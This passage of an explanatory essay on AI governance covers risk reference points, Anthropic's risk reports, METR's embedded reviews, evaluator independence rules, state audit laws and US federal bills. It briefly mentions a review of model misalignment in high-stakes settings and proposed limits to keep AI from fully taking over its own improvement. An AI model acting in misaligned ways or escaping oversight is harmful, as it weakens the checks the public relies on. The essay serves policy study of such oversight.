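A fixed reference point would stop this. Suppose a regulator allowed no model to be more than 50% riskier than a model from a chosen date. If each release were 10% riskier than the last, the fourth would pass at 1.46 times the reference model's risk and the fifth would fail at 1.61 times. The regulator would occasionally have to update the reference as defenses and criminals' other options changed, but it would have to do so openly.

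Anthropic's newer policy partly protects against drift. Its risk reports assess overall risk as well as marginal risk. If a decision to go ahead depends partly on marginal risk, the report must be approved by the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the company's directors. The company has also promised a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguards if it can do so at similar cost, so comparison with rivals can sometimes raise its standards. SaferAI would add an absolute limit, because otherwise companies could all stay in line with one another while the industry became more dangerous.

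### Who chooses the reviewer

Under version 3.0, Anthropic had to get an outside review only if a model was extremely capable and the company had significantly redacted the report. Since April 2026, the trust has been able to request other reviews and must approve the reviewers, but Anthropic still selects them.

METR's work in 2026 shows how much the terms of a review can vary. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have redacted the review or vetoed its publication but did neither, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. For the study of research speed, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR's staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, doing the work of about two and a half full-time people,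 and interviewed about 15 employees. But the report discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to keep it from helping competitors, so readers can't check much of the reasoning behind METR's verdict.

METR took no payment from Anthropic, though it accepted free use of the company's models for the work. Taking no payment removes one of the conflicts of interest that corrupted Gujarat's pollution audits. But Anthropic still decides which evaluators get access, and an evaluator that annoys the company may not get it again.

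More than 100 researchers and other specialists proposed rules for embedded evaluators in AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Evaluators should keep full editorial control, have no other significant business with AI companies and accept no reward that depends on their findings. These conditions would rule out a bonus for a favorable report, but a developer could still pick its evaluator and pay a flat fee. They also ask companies to admit several evaluators and let them publish their disagreements, which would limit what a developer could gain by picking one lenient group.

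Other developers have begun to give outside evaluators access. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November 2026. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers the assessors credible but argues that they will get less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. In GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear route for raising urgent concerns. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that even evaluators inside a company may achieve little if their findings do not influence its decisions.

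These commitments are voluntary, and the law may sometimes discourage firm ones. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own published safety policy. A developer can reduce that risk by promising less or by using vaguer words, because a numerical limit is easier to violate than a promise to act "as appropriate". A law that set the same minimum limit for every developer would remove much of the advantage of vagueness.

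California and dozens of countries want compulsory audits, according to Johnson (2026) in *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, though lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes Illinois's law as the first in any US state to require yearly independent audits of large AI developers, starting in 2028. If developers hire the auditors, the audits will have the conflict of interest that Gujarat had to correct. A state agency could instead assign auditors at random and pay them from a charge on all the developers. Krywko observes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them, so the agency may have difficulty finding enough qualified auditors.

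According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*, Congress had three major proposals before it on 4 December 2026, none of which had become law. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, so developers would not choose their own reviewers. The MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company released an advanced model. Developers would then gain a great deal from a favorable assessment, so the assessor's independence would be very important. The FRONTIER Act would set up evaluations but no binding federal safety standards. Anthropic had also circulated its own draft, which leaked in October. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged it stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others, and objected to how much state law it would override.

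Amodei has since set out broader principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which calls for risk assessments, audits, evaluators inside companies, and speed limits to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement. A speed limit would put a number much like Anthropic's factor of two into law. Regulators would have to set the index, the baseline and the method before any company came near the limit, because METR's estimates for a single company ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR did the analysis.
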